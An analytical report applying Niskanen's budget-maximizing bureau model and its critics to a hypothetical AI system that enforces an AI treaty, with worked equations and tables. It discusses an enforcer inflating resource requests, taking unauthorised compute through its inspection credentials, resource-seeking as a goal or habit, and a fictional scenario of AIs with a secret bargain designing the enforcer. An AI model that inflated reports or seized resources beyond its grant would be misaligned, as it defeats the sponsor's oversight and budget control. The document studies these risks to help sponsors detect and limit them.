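# Niskanen's budget-maximizing bureau and the sources of an AI enforcer's demand for resources

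## What an AI enforcer is and what it could ask for

Public choice theory is the branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as people with interests of their own, much as the rest of economics treats buyers and sellers. In one of its best-known claims, the American economist William Niskanen argued that public agencies press for larger budgets than the public would want because the officials who run them benefit from running larger ones. His claim depends on officials having salaries and careers, which a computer program does not have.

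AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could come to act against the intentions of the people who build and use them, have separate reasons for expecting some systems to seek resources. Both lines of thought apply to an AI enforcer, a system that would enforce a few rules on behalf of governments. No such system exists yet, and almost nobody has written about whether one would press for a bigger budget, as Niskanen expected agencies to do. Any answer has to rely on related evidence, such as studies of human agencies, arguments about goal-directed machines and experiments with present-day AI agents, and some of it will be inference.

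In this report, an AI enforcer is an AI system whose job is to detect or stop breaches of a small set of rules. Its mandate consists of a task, limits on how the system may pursue it, and a criterion for judging success. "Narrow" describes only the task, and enforcing even a one-line rule may require thousands of cameras.

Three kinds of human organisation deal with the system. The sponsor grants the budget. The operator runs the system, configures it and speaks for it to the sponsor. Suppliers sell the models, computing power ("compute") and sensors. A resource demand means either asking for more compute, sensors or access, or taking them without a grant.

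### Who has proposed such a system

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine. Bostrom wrote that such a machine might act only as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", for example by guaranteeing security, while people hardly noticed it from day to day. He warned against assuming that a singleton would share the usual faults of large human bureaucracies, including the tendency to expand their own powers. Some singletons would have this tendency and others might not, but he did not say what would determine whether a machine had it.

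His warning applies only partly to a narrow enforcer. Unlike a singleton, which has nobody above it and can levy its own taxes, an enforcer with a mandate has a sponsor. If it wants more resources, it must either ask the sponsor for them or take them.

A more recent essay, *Freeing Thucydides*, draws the idea of an enforcer from the theory of war. A rising state cannot bind its future self, so a declining rival has no reason to trust its promises and may prefer to fight early. Inside a country, people can rely on contracts because the state punishes whoever breaks them. Countries have no enforcer that can detect and punish cheating and that both sides can safely trust with private information. The essay suggests that AI systems that leaders already rely on to run armies and economies could negotiate the missing agreements and might also end up enforcing them. That AIs could construct such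 deals is presented as a guess.

Access to private information is one resource an AI enforcer could ask for. A government that would never let a rival's inspector read its server logs might let a machine read them if the machine could report only "breach" or "no breach". This is an attraction of an AI enforcer, but it also weakens a common reason for refusing access, so the machine could plausibly ask for more than any human inspectorate would.

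The most detailed picture of an AI enforcer comes from a fictional scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, whose author worked with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three rival AI systems design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce an arms-control treaty on AI. Consensus-1 has to run on the majority of the world's AI chips, and factories need almost a year to make enough new chips that can run nothing else. In the meantime, governments shut down roughly 90% of the compute relevant to AI, cut the fast cables between the remaining processors, post inspectors from several nations on site, and search for undeclared computing clusters, which they hope to keep below 5% of the total. The scenario is not evidence that any of this would happen, but it shows how many resources enforcing a single prohibition can require when people try to think it through.

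*Treaty-Following AI* describes a related but different kind of AI agent, which carries out a government's instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Such an agent restrains its own actions and doesn't need to watch anyone else, so it lacks the enforcer's most obvious reason for wanting sensors and access.

### A treaty cap on training runs

There are already many proposals for treaties that an enforcer might police. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training. It sets the limits in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations that a computation uses, and verifies compliance by tracking AI chips and checking their use. *Introducing Plan A* would send all AI chips, new and existing, to secure data centres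 that both countries audit. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on another plan for a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for futuristic technology, because the two governments could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

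*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains why an agreement would cap training runs. Ideally the rules would ban dangerous AI development and deployment directly, but people understand the dangers too poorly to write that rule, so the size of a training run serves as a proxy. The verifier first excludes all the compute that could not support a large run, which spares people with a personal computer from checks, and then confirms that the rest is not being used for one.

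Suppose a group of states signs a treaty whose only rule is that nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations without a licence. (This figure and the others in the example are invented.) A treaty council acts as sponsor and votes a yearly allotment of compute, sensors and access rights. A secretariat operates the AI enforcer, and private firms supply it. The enforcer monitors data centres and reports suspected breaches to the council, which decides how to respond.

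The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the seconds they work. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so reaching the cap takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for a hundred days, or 7,900 chips for a year. A site with 1,000 such chips would need about eight years to reach the cap on its own, and the enforcer might reasonably ignore it. But eight such sites working together could reach the cap in a year. Whether the enforcer can ignore small sites therefore depends on whether developers can split one run among them, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that decentralised training of this sort is increasingly successful. As it improves, more sites become worth watching, even if the treaty stays the same.

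Each resource does something different for the enforcer.

The system needs compute for analysis. It has to compare declared workloads with power use, read images, follow chip sales through the accounts of many firms, and perhaps rerun samples of a declared computation to see whether the results match. With more compute, it can cover more sites, or check the same sites more often and in finer detail.

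Sensors supply the observations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists security cameras inside data centres, to show that nobody tampers with or diverts chips, and satellite or aerial images, including infrared, to find undeclared data centres. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds monitoring of energy consumption.

Access covers whatever a camera cannot see, such as server logs, buildings and company records. Chip producers and sellers could report every transfer of AI chips, a measure *International Agreements on AI Safety* adopts from earlier work on compute governance. Suppliers of cooling or electrical equipment could also share their records, which might reveal a hidden site. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear facilities, partly by visiting during construction, so that nobody can build in hidden rooms or piping. AI inspectors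 could do the same to find rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

None of these lists has a natural end. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists an asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the field's challenges. Finding one hidden cluster proves that a breach is possible, but no number of clean inspections proves that no hidden cluster exists. The same work also identifies a tradeoff between transparency and security. In the treaty example, every log that a state opens to the enforcer may expose something the state would rather keep secret, and the state bears the harm. Unless the mandate requires the enforcer to weigh that harm, nothing in its task gives it a reason to limit its requests.

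### Asking, overstating and taking

Three different acts can look like "demanding resources". Suppose the council wants the enforcer to catch nine in ten breaches within thirty days, and the enforcer's best estimate is that this takes 800 chips for its own analysis.

A request to the council for 800 chips is accurate if it matches the enforcer's best estimate of what it needs, even if 800 is double last year's allotment. The estimate itself may be wrong. If 500 chips would have been enough, the enforcer has made an honest error that better measurement would correct.

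A request for 1,200 that leaves out the analysis pointing to 800 is inflated. It harms the council's judgement because the council can no longer tell what resources its own standard requires, so it cannot decide whether the standard is worth them.

Now suppose the council grants 600 chips, and the enforcer starts analysis jobs on 200 idle chips at a data centre where it holds credentials for inspection. It has taken resources without a grant, although its estimate was honest and the total is exactly the 800 the job required. It has overridden the council's right to refuse, and with it any limit the council meant the budget to impose.

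Let *e* be the best estimate of need, *r* the request, *g* the grant and *u* the actual use. An accurate request has *r* = *e*, an inflated one has *r* > *e*, and taking means *u* > *g*. A system can inflate its requests without taking, or take without inflating, so auditing its estimates won't detect taking and access controls won't prevent inflated requests.

The symbols also don't show who acted. If the enforcer puts the need at 800 and the secretariat files for 1,200, the council sees only one inflated request.

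### Where a demand could start, and how to tell

An AI enforcer's demand for resources could come from its own reasoning about its goal. A system that plans competently may work out that more compute would help it catch more breaches, and ask for compute on those grounds. Writers on AI safety have argued that agents with very different goals would all seek resources in this way. The demand could also come from the people and firms around the system. An operator may gain standing from a larger programme, a supplier sells more if the enforcer uses more, and council members may like to be seen funding security.

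An AI enforcer could demand resources without either of these. A model that earned high scores in training by opening every file and calling every tool within reach may keep doing so in deployment out of habit, without any plan. The mandate alone can also create the demand. Any conscientious enforcer, human or machine, would ask for more if told to "let no illegal run go undetected" than if told to "inspect two hundred sites a year."

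The origin of a demand is the component whose replacement would make the demand go away. Suppose the council receives a request to double the enforcer's compute. It keeps the mandate, the secretariat and the suppliers the same, but replaces the model with one of equal skill and a different training history. If the request disappears, it came from something in the first model. If the request comes back unchanged, the council should test the other components. For instance, it could swap a secretariat whose own funding grows with the programme for one that works for a fixed fee, or swap the mandate for the version with two hundred inspections.

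Replacing the model would not show whether the demand comes from reasoning or habit, because both are part of the model. To find out, the council would have to show the system convincing evidence that extra compute would not raise the detection rate. The demand should then stop if it rested on reasoning about the goal, but would probably continue if it was a habit.

The test can be applied to Consensus-1, the fictional enforcer, which claims most of the world's AI chips. Any other program in the same role would need the same chips, because the treaty works by filling the world's data centres with hardware that can run only the enforcer. The demand therefore comes from the treaty's design rather than from the enforcer's own desire for resources. If the treaty relied instead on the tamper-resistant "server verifiers" that the scenario's auditors use in the interim, the enforcer would no longer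 have that reason to claim the chips. In the story, however, the design was chosen by three AI systems with a secret bargain of their own to protect, so a test that clears the enforcer does not clear everyone who shaped its mandate.

The test has two complications. First, several components can be jointly necessary. An open-ended mandate may produce no demand from a system too simple to plan, and a capable planner may ask for nothing extra under a mandate it can finish, but together they can produce requests. Replacing either would then end the requests, so the test identifies both as sources, and it would be a mistake to argue over which is the "real" origin. Second, each component can be sufficient by itself. If the secretariat would have padded the request whatever the model did, and the model would have overstated its needs whatever the secretariat did, replacing only one changes little,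 so neither seems to be a source. Their effect becomes visible only when both are replaced at once.

Nobody can rerun a human agency's budget round from last year with a different director and everything else unchanged. Part of this may be feasible with software, because an operator could run two models on the same records under the same mandate and compare their requests for resources. However, the models might behave differently in a trial than in real use, and the trial would leave out the council's politics.

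The origin of the demand matters because each remedy addresses only particular causes. Retraining the model does not change the incentives of a supplier whose revenue rises with every sensor. A fixed-fee contract removes the operator's reason to pad requests, but the enforcer may still have a task it can never finish. A tighter mandate does not remove a habit of grabbing access. If two components are jointly necessary to produce the demand, the council can repair whichever is cheaper. If either is enough alone, the council may carry out a sound reform, see no change in the next budget request, and wrongly conclude that it reformed the wrong component.

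## Niskanen's model of the budget-maximizing bureau

In the 1960s economists had a detailed theory of how firms decide what to produce but no comparable theory for public agencies. Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) offered a first version of one. He worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses at the time, and according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), his early career as a policy analyst had shown him the deficiencies of bureaucracy.

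Niskanen studied the bureau, a non-profit organisation that receives at least part of its income as a periodic grant instead of selling its output unit by unit. Its sponsor is usually a legislature or one of its committees. In 1971 he expanded the paper into a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. The book keeps the paper's core argument and includes chapters on bureaus that supply several services, "mixed" bureaus that also sell some of their output, and the way legislatures buy public services. He concluded that the typical bureau is too big, grows too quickly, relies too heavily on capital and takes advantage of its sponsor.

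### The assumptions

Niskanen assumed that the head of a bureau seeks the largest total budget the sponsor will accept. He listed what the official might care about: salary, perquisites, public reputation, power, patronage, ease of managing the bureau and ease of making changes. He contended that all of these rise with the budget. *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy* (Dollery and Hamburger, 1995) explains that Niskanen's book qualifies this claim for the last two items. A big bureau is not easier to run or to change than a small one, but a growing budget makes both jobs easier. The official need not care strongly about every item, so long as a larger budget leaves him better off overall. The book also assumes that a single senior official decides for the whole bureau and maximizes the budget over his time in office.

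Niskanen thought the assumption also covered public-spirited officials, since they need money to make changes that benefit the public. He was writing about people, but this part of his argument does not depend on pay. An AI enforcer could resemble such an official if it pursued its task in a way that made extra resources useful. The equations below require only a decision-maker who prefers more money to less.

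The bureau also offers its entire output in exchange for a total budget. A defence ministry, for example, proposes a year's defence for a year's appropriation, whereas a shop sets a price per unit and lets the customer decide how many to buy. Niskanen credited the economist Gordon Tullock with seeing that this puts the bureau in the position of a monopolist who can make an all-or-nothing offer. A customer who can buy one unit at a time stops when the next unit is not worth its price, and benefits because the earlier units were worth more to him than he paid. Economists call that benefit consumer surplus. An all-or-nothing offer lets the seller take all of it, because the customer must either pay the full worth of the package or go without.

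The remaining assumptions concern the sponsor. As Miller and Moe (1983) restate them in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, only the bureau knows what its output costs, and it also knows exactly how much the sponsor would pay for each level of output. The sponsor can only accept or reject the bureau's offer, and if it rejects the offer, it gets no service.

Miller and Moe find this strange, since such a legislature would be telling the seller what it would pay for each level of service and letting the seller pick the level. They report that Niskanen offered a justification late in the book. Legislatures leave each bureau to a committee, whose members tend to want more of the bureau's service than the legislature as a whole does. The committee brings a single proposal to the floor for a yes-or-no vote, and the legislature will pass anything it likes even slightly better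 than nothing. The committee, rather than the bureau, then makes the all-or-nothing offer, and the bureau benefits because the committee also wants more of its service. Niskanen left the committee out of his equations, and Miller and Moe complain that this makes it impossible to tell whether the bureau or the legislature is to blame for the result.

### From the assumptions to a budget

The treaty example can give the algebra something to count. Let *Q* be the number of site inspections that the enforcer carries out in a year. The council values the first inspections most, because they go to the largest data centres, and values each further one a little less. Niskanen wrote the value of one more unit as

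*V* = *a* − *bQ*,

where *a* is the value of the very first unit and *b* is the rate at which the value falls. The average value of the first *Q* units is *a* − *bQ*/2, so together they are worth

*B* = *aQ* − (*b*/2)*Q*².

This is also the largest budget the council would accept for *Q* inspections, because at that price the council is only as well off as it would be with no inspections.

On the cost side, one more unit costs at least *c* + 2*dQ*, which rises with output because the bureau has to bid for scarcer staff and equipment. The least total cost is then

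*TC* = *cQ* + *dQ*².

The head of the bureau wants *B* to be as large as possible, provided that it covers *TC*. Each extra inspection adds to the acceptable budget as long as the council places any value on it, and that value reaches zero at *Q* = *a*/*b*. The bureau will go that far if it can afford to. If it cannot, it stops where the budget only just pays for the output. Setting *B* equal to *TC* and dividing by *Q* gives

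*Q* = 2(*a* − *c*)/(*b* + 2*d*).

The bureau's output is whichever of the two figures is smaller. (The book writes the budget as *aQ* − *bQ*², so its *b* is half the one used here and its formulas look slightly different.)

Niskanen illustrated the result with *a* = 200, *b* = 1, *c* = 75 and *d* = 0.25. Additional inspections stop having value at 200, but the bureau's budget covers only 2 × 125/1.5, or 166.7. The council values that output at 19,444, which is both the budget the bureau requests and the cost of production. Niskanen compared this with what private sellers would do under the same conditions.

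| | Private monopoly | Competitive industry | Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 50 | 100 | 166.7 |
| Revenue or budget | 7,500 | 10,000 | 19,444 |
| Least total cost | 4,375 | 10,000 | 19,444 |
| Profit | 3,125 | 0 | 0 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,250 | 5,000 | 0 |

The bureau produces too much, whereas a monopolist would produce too little. A competitive industry would stop at 100 inspections, which the council values at 15,000 and gets for 10,000. The bureau adds another 66.7 inspections, which are worth 4,444 to the council and cost 9,444. The loss of 5,000 on these cancels the net gain from the first 100. The council ends up no better off than if it had never set up the enforcer, although the bureau's suppliers gain.

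This bureau produces every inspection at the lowest possible cost, so an auditor looking for wasted money would find none. The fault is that it produces too many inspections, and nobody can tell that without knowing what the later ones are worth.

How much the bureau overproduces depends on why its costs rise. If they rise because suppliers can charge more as demand grows, part of the extra cost is a transfer to the suppliers, and the best output is the competitive 100. Miller and Moe put the best output where the bureau's own marginal cost equals marginal value, which with these numbers is 83.3, exactly half of what the bureau produces. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, objects that they misidentify the competitive supply curve, but the bureau produces too much by either standard.

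Niskanen chose the numbers for illustration, and the 1968 paper contains no data. He called his conclusions "serious charges" and suggested testing them by comparing bureaus with private firms that do similar work, such as public hospitals with private ones, or the Social Security Administration with insurance companies. For a sole producer like the Department of Defense, he could suggest only comparisons over time or with similar bureaus in other jurisdictions.

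### When the sponsor wants more

Suppose the council becomes much more worried about illegal training runs and *a* doubles to 400, while costs stay the same. The bureau could now cover its costs for up to 433 inspections, but it stops at 400 because the council places no value on any beyond that. The council would accept a budget of up to 80,000 for 400 inspections, which cost at least 70,000 to carry out.

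The difference of 10,000 is slack, the part of a budget above the least cost of producing the promised output. Niskanen called it "fat". In this version of the model, the official has no better use for slack than to spend it, for example on unnecessary staff, and he must spend it to keep the budget from looking too big. In later versions, officials can value the slack itself.

With *b*, *c* and *d* at Niskanen's values, the boundary between the model's two regions is at *a* = 300. Below 300, in what Niskanen called the budget-constrained region, production costs limit the bureau's output, and it produces too much, though cheaply. Above 300, in the demand-constrained region, the bureau is limited only by how much the sponsor could want, and it both produces too much and pays too much to produce it. The general formula for the boundary is *a* = 2*bc*/(*b* − 2*d*), which has a meaningful solution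 only if 2*d* is smaller than *b*. Otherwise, costs rise so fast that the bureau always runs out of money before it meets the sponsor's full demand, so there is no slack however much the sponsor values the output.

In the demand-constrained region, the sponsor also has trouble finding out how much it is overpaying. Past budgets don't reveal the true cost of output, because the bureau charges whatever the sponsor thinks each extra unit is worth and then spends the money. An analyst who compares increases in the budget with increases in output will therefore measure the sponsor's own valuation. Each unit will appear to cost less than the one before because the sponsor values it less. To learn the true cost, the analyst has to estimate from the ground up what staff and equipment the work requires, and Niskanen warned that the bureau would not cooperate.

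The bureau also gains by making the sponsor want more. Raising *a* by one adds about 211 to the budget when *a* is 200, and about 400 when *a* is 400. Niskanen expected officials to spend a significant part of their time on promotion, particularly on describing their output as a public "need" or a military "requirement" that somebody must meet regardless of cost. A sponsor who accepts that description no longer asks what the next unit is worth. Treaty enforcement would be easy to describe this way, because a council can easily come to think of a single undetected training run as intolerable.

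Conybeare points out that Niskanen's 1968 model is a theory of how large government is and does not by itself explain why government grows. In the model, a bureau's output changes only when the sponsor's valuation or the cost of production changes. The model would therefore not explain why an AI enforcer asked for more resources every year while both stayed the same.

### When costs fall

The cost of computing has been falling for decades, so it is worth knowing what the model predicts for a bureau whose work becomes cheaper. Niskanen kept the sponsor's valuation at *a* = 200 and varied *c*, the starting level of marginal cost. His formulas give these results:

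| *c* | Output | Budget | Least total cost | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 133.3 | 17,778 | 17,778 | 0 |
| 75 | 166.7 | 19,444 | 19,444 | 0 |
| 50 | 200 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 25 | 200 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |

As *c* falls from 100 to 50, the bureau spends all the savings on more output. Its output grows by 1.33 units for each unit of cost reduction, compared with 0.8 for a competitive industry. The budget also rises, but more and more slowly, because each added inspection is worth less to the council than the last. At *c* = 50, one more inspection would be worth nothing to the council. Further savings leave output and budget unchanged and become waste, which makes up a quarter of the budget at *c* = 25.

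The sponsor gains nothing at any point in the table because it always pays exactly what the output is worth to it. If a competitive industry supplied the inspections, a fall in *c* from 75 to 50 would raise the sponsor's surplus from 5,000 to 7,200. Applied to an AI enforcer, the model implies that cheaper chips would first give the council more surveillance than it would have chosen to buy, and then a surplus of idle resources, but not a cheaper enforcer.

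Niskanen applied the same reasoning to Tullock's puzzle that bureaus try to cut costs yet openly waste huge amounts of money. A new bureau, or one whose costs have just risen, can usually afford less output than its sponsor would pay for, so any saving lets it grow. An older bureau with a keen sponsor gains nothing by economizing, and Niskanen wrote that such bureaus "couldn't care less". A bureau with several products may do both. He expected the Department of Defense to economize on some outputs and keep costs on others high enough to use up the available money.

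### What each assumption contributes

The official's desire for a larger budget makes the bureau choose the most expensive package that the sponsor will accept. Without that desire, the bureau could still make an all-or-nothing offer but would have no reason to make it so large. One of Niskanen's proposed reforms was to counter this desire by paying the top 5% of a bureau's staff less as its budget rose, for a given output, so that they would look for the cheapest way to deliver what the sponsor had ordered. The proposal depends on measuring output well and on officials caring about their pay. It has no obvious counterpart for a machine, and it might not work on officials whom the economist Anthony Downs called zealots, who care about the bureau's output and not about personal gain.

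The all-or-nothing offer causes the excess output. Conybeare shows this using a reply that Thompson made to Niskanen in 1973. In this version, the sponsor still doesn't know the bureau's costs, but instead of a lump sum it pays a flat rate per unit, equal to what the last unit on offer is worth to it. The bureau's budget is then *Q*(*a* − *bQ*). With Niskanen's original numbers, the largest such budget is 10,000, for an output of 100. This just covers the cost, and the bureau behaves exactly like a competitive industry. With *a* = 400, the bureau would still be wasteful, collecting 40,000 for work that costs 25,000, but it would not overproduce. It would produce 200 inspections, fewer than the 260 that a competitive industry would supply.

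The council can recover the wasted 10,000 only if it knows the bureau's costs and can make a counter-offer. If it knew that the 400 inspections cost only 70,000 but could only vote yes or no, it would have no reason to reject a budget of 80,000, because the inspections are worth that much to it. A council that could negotiate but didn't know the cost would not know what to offer. Publishing an AI enforcer's compute logs would therefore not be enough to reduce its budget if the council still had to accept or reject the whole programme.

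The model also assumes that the sponsor gets nothing if it refuses the bureau's offer. Suppose instead that the council could refuse and buy 100 inspections elsewhere for 10,000, which would leave it with a surplus of 5,000. The bureau would then have to leave the council with a surplus of at least 5,000. The largest output that allows this and still covers the bureau's costs is 100 inspections, so the whole excess disappears, even though the official still wants the largest possible budget and still makes an all-or-nothing offer.

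Niskanen's preferred remedy was competition between bureaus. He wanted legislatures to encourage new bureaus, let existing ones take on each other's work, and shift work towards whichever performed best. In his equations, competition flattens the sponsor's demand curve, because the sponsor will not pay any bureau much more than the going rate. If *b* falls to 0.125 and *a* to 112.5, which keeps the competitive output at 100, the bureau produces only 120 units at a cost of 105 each. He thought reformers who merged bureaus with similar functions were doing the opposite of what efficiency required. He also proposed contracting work out to private firms, which would leave government to do little more than review and award the contracts.

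An AI enforcer for a treaty would probably be a sole supplier by design. Rival governments might agree on one system that they both trust with their server logs, but they would have little wish to open those logs to a second system just to create competition. If so, the council's only alternative to the enforcer's proposal might be no enforcement at all. Few human agencies fit that assumption so well.

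## How the result changes with the official's aim and the sponsor's power

Niskanen's first model assumes that the head of the bureau wants the largest possible budget and that the sponsor can do little to resist. Niskanen and his critics later relaxed both assumptions. An AI enforcer could have a different aim from the official in Niskanen's model, and its sponsor could be stronger than the one in the model, because a council can measure a computer's work more easily than a ministry's.

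### From the whole budget to the slack

In the most common case of the first model, the bureau produces too much but wastes nothing. According to The Monkey Cage, Niskanen's seminars made it clear that this result troubled him. He had seen waste in many agencies, not only in those with unusually eager sponsors.

In 1974, the economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger proposed instead that officials try to maximize slack, which they called the discretionary budget. Officials cannot take this money home as pay, so they spend it on extra staff, equipment and office comforts. In *Bureaucrats and Politicians* (1975), Niskanen accepted the idea and apologised for missing its importance in his first reply.

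He then built it into a more general model. The official wants income and perquisites, and both depend on the bureau's output and on its slack, to degrees that the sponsor's system of rewards determines. If *m* is the weight on output and *n* the weight on slack, the official maximizes

*Q*ᵐ(*B* − *TC*)ⁿ,

and the bureau's output is

*Q* = [(*m* + *n*)/(*m* + 2*n*)] × 2(*a* − *c*)/(*b* + 2*d*).

The second factor is the output at which the budget just covers the cost, which is 166.7 in Niskanen's 1968 example. An official who cares only about output produces the full amount, and one who cares only about slack produces half of it. An official who cares half as much about output as about slack produces 100, the same as a competitive industry, and one who cares more about output than that produces more.

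In *A Reassessment*, Niskanen (1996) called his first theory incomplete and, in an important respect, wrong, and he replaced budget maximization with slack maximization. He suspected that his years as a defence analyst had misled him. Military officers can win promotion only within their own service, so they have a stronger reason to want it to grow than officials who can move to another agency. The revised theory predicts that bureaus are normally wasteful, that their budgets are too large, and that their output may even be too small.

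### Three aims on the same curves

Niskanen later treated his earlier model as a special case that fits the officials Downs called zealots. A zealot has a reason to cut waste, because the savings pay for more output. Niskanen thought that zealots usually lose, because other officials and politicians prefer to spend the money in other ways.

The table applies each aim to Niskanen's 1968 curves, with *b* = 1, *c* = 75 and *d* = 0.25. His 1968 figures cover only the budget maximizer, so the other rows are new calculations from the same equations.

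| Sponsor's valuation | Official's aim | Output | Budget | Least total cost | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 200 | Largest budget | 166.7 | 19,444 | 19,444 | 0 |
| *a* = 200 | Largest output (zealot) | 166.7 | 19,444 | 19,444 | 0 |
| *a* = 200 | Largest slack | 83.3 | 13,194 | 7,986 | 5,208 |
| *a* = 400 | Largest budget | 400 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| *a* = 400 | Largest output (zealot) | 433.3 | 79,444 | 79,444 | 0 |
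| *a* = 400 | Largest slack | 216.7 | 63,194 | 27,986 | 35,208 |

At *a* = 200, the zealot and the budget maximizer behave identically, because neither output nor the budget can rise without the other. At *a* = 400, the budget maximizer stops at 400 inspections and wastes 10,000, while the zealot accepts a slightly smaller budget and spends all of it on inspecting, which pays for 33.3 more inspections. On Niskanen's straight-line curve, these extra inspections have negative value. The council might dislike them because each one exposes more of its members' secrets, but it still accepts the package because the whole is worth its price.

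The slack maximizer has the smallest budget and the most waste. It stops adding inspections when the next one would cost the bureau more than the council would pay for it, as would a profit-seeking firm that could make the same all-or-nothing offer. Conybeare points out that when Niskanen compared bureaus with private monopolists, he assumed that the monopolists could not make such an offer. If it could, a private monopolist would produce 83.3 inspections instead of 50.

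A competitive industry would produce 100 inspections, compared with the bureau's 83.3, because input prices rise with output. When the bureau expands, it bids up the price of inspectors and equipment for all its inspections. At 83.3 inspections the average cost is 95.8, but one more would add 116.7 to the total cost, exactly what the council would pay for it. Each firm in a competitive industry is too small to move input prices, so it ignores this effect, and the industry grows until average cost equals the price. Expanding from 83.3 to 100 inspections would reduce the bureau's slack by 208. If input prices did not rise (*d* = 0), the bureau and the industry would produce the same output.

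The zealot's rows are the important ones for an AI enforcer, because oversupply does not require a selfish motive. A system devoted to inspecting sites would produce the same excess as an ambitious official if it knew its costs better than the council did and could present its programme as a single package. Its request would even be accurate in that it would match the system's best estimate of need, because 166.7 inspections do cost 19,444.

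This inference depends on what the system counts as output. Niskanen's zealot values every inspection, however little it is worth to anyone else. An enforcer that aimed to maximize the council's gain would carry out 83.3 inspections, as the slack maximizer does, but would ask for a budget of only 7,986.

### What the sponsor gives away

Miller and Moe keep the budget-maximizing official and change the sponsor. In their model, a committee makes the final decision and pays a flat price for each unit of output. It does not know the bureau's costs or try to work them out. Miller and Moe compare two ways of running the negotiation.

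Under "demand-revealing" oversight, the committee first discloses how much it would buy at each price, and the bureau then names the price that suits it best. With *a* = 200, the committee buys 100 inspections for 10,000, the same as under Thompson's flat rate.

Under "demand-concealing" oversight, the bureau must first state how much it would supply at each price. A budget maximizer that knows nothing about the committee's demand does best by answering truthfully. At any given price, its budget grows with quantity, so it offers the largest quantity whose cost that price covers. Its answers therefore reveal its average cost curve. The committee uses them to choose 83.3 inspections at 95.8 each and keeps a surplus of 5,208, exactly the sum that a slack maximizer with an all-or-nothing offer would have kept for itself.

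Miller and Moe also analyse a profit-seeking contractor and note that an official who wants slack would behave the same way. Applying their formulas to Niskanen's curves at *a* = 200 gives the following results, with the council's surplus in brackets.

| Official's aim | All-or-nothing offer | Flat price, council reveals demand | Flat price, bureau goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest budget | 166.7 (0) | 100 (5,000) | 83.3 (5,208) |
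| Largest output | 166.7 (0) | 100 (5,000) | 83.3 (5,208) |
| Largest slack | 83.3 (0) | 50 (1,250) | 62.5 (3,906) |

Requiring a flat price leaves the council better off in every row, even though the official's aim stays the same. For the first two aims, it removes most of the excess output if the council reveals its demand, and all of it if the bureau names its price first. The slack maximizer had no excess, and a flat price pushes its output below 83.3, which Miller and Moe count as the best level. The rule helps even if the council adopts it out of habit. Without it, a bureau that knows the council's demand can claim that each level of output costs exactly what the council would pay for it. The rule prevents this by making the bureau state its costs in a form the council chose.

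Concealment is more fragile, because a budget maximizer that learned the council's demand would quote a flat 100 instead of its true costs, raising its budget from 7,986 to 10,000. Miller and Moe expect the bureau to learn something from every decision, although a committee's demand also shifts with its membership and current issues. They warn against budget reforms that make legislators state their demand, because the bureau can exploit it.

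A treaty council would struggle to hide its demand from an AI enforcer. The system needs the detection standard to plan, and it could read every public debate about the treaty. The operator could withhold budget papers, but the mandate itself would reveal a good deal about the council's demand. Paying per inspection would be easier to arrange, since inspections are easy to count. But the council wants to catch breaches, and a system paid per inspection would benefit from choosing the easiest sites.

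### A divided council

These results assume that the committee shares the views of the whole council. Miller and Moe drop this assumption by dividing the legislature into three equal groups that pay equal taxes but value the service differently. The group that values it most runs the committee, and the middle group has the deciding vote.

A budget-maximizing bureau can produce far too much or nothing at all, depending on how concern is spread across the council. Suppose the states most afraid of illegal training runs form the committee that supervises the enforcer. If they account for two-thirds of the council's willingness to pay for the first inspection and the middle group for one-third, the committee pushes output to the most the middle group will accept. That is 166.7 inspections when *a* = 200, so Niskanen's result returns, whichever side goes first. If the middle group accounts for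 a fifth, it will approve no more than 60 inspections, and if it accounts for an eighth, it will approve none.

Miller and Moe conclude that the organisation of the legislature deserves more blame than the officials do. Niskanen moved somewhat closer to their view in his reassessment. He came to see the bureau and its committee as allies who bargain mainly over how to divide the slack. Committee members can threaten closer monitoring and drop the threat in return for a say in where the bureau places jobs and contracts. They have little reason to eliminate waste, since they would have to do the work of finding it and the savings would go to all voters. He admitted that he did not know how to divide the blame, and compared the question to asking which blade of a pair of scissors does the cutting.

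An AI enforcer could likewise waste resources even if its costs were perfectly visible, because a council member whose country makes the sensors might see the waste and approve of it.

### Menus of options

One remedy is to make the bureau offer several programmes at different prices instead of a single package. This is useless if the bureau sets the prices and knows what the council would pay. It would offer 50 inspections for 8,750, 100 for 15,000 and 166.7 for 19,444, and the council would gain nothing from any of them.

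If the council can measure the least cost of each programme and insist on paying no more, the same menu looks different:

| Inspections | Worth to the council | Least total cost | Council's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8,750 | 4,375 | 4,375 |
| 83.3 | 13,194 | 7,986 | 5,208 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 166.7 | 19,444 | 19,444 | 0 |

The council would now choose one of the two middle options. This remedy works whichever of the three aims the official has. It stops the zealot from choosing the quantity and the slack maximizer from choosing the price. For an AI with measurable costs, it is probably the most useful of the remedies, as long as the council can pick from the menu. Rival governments that took years to agree on one programme may be unwilling to choose among four.

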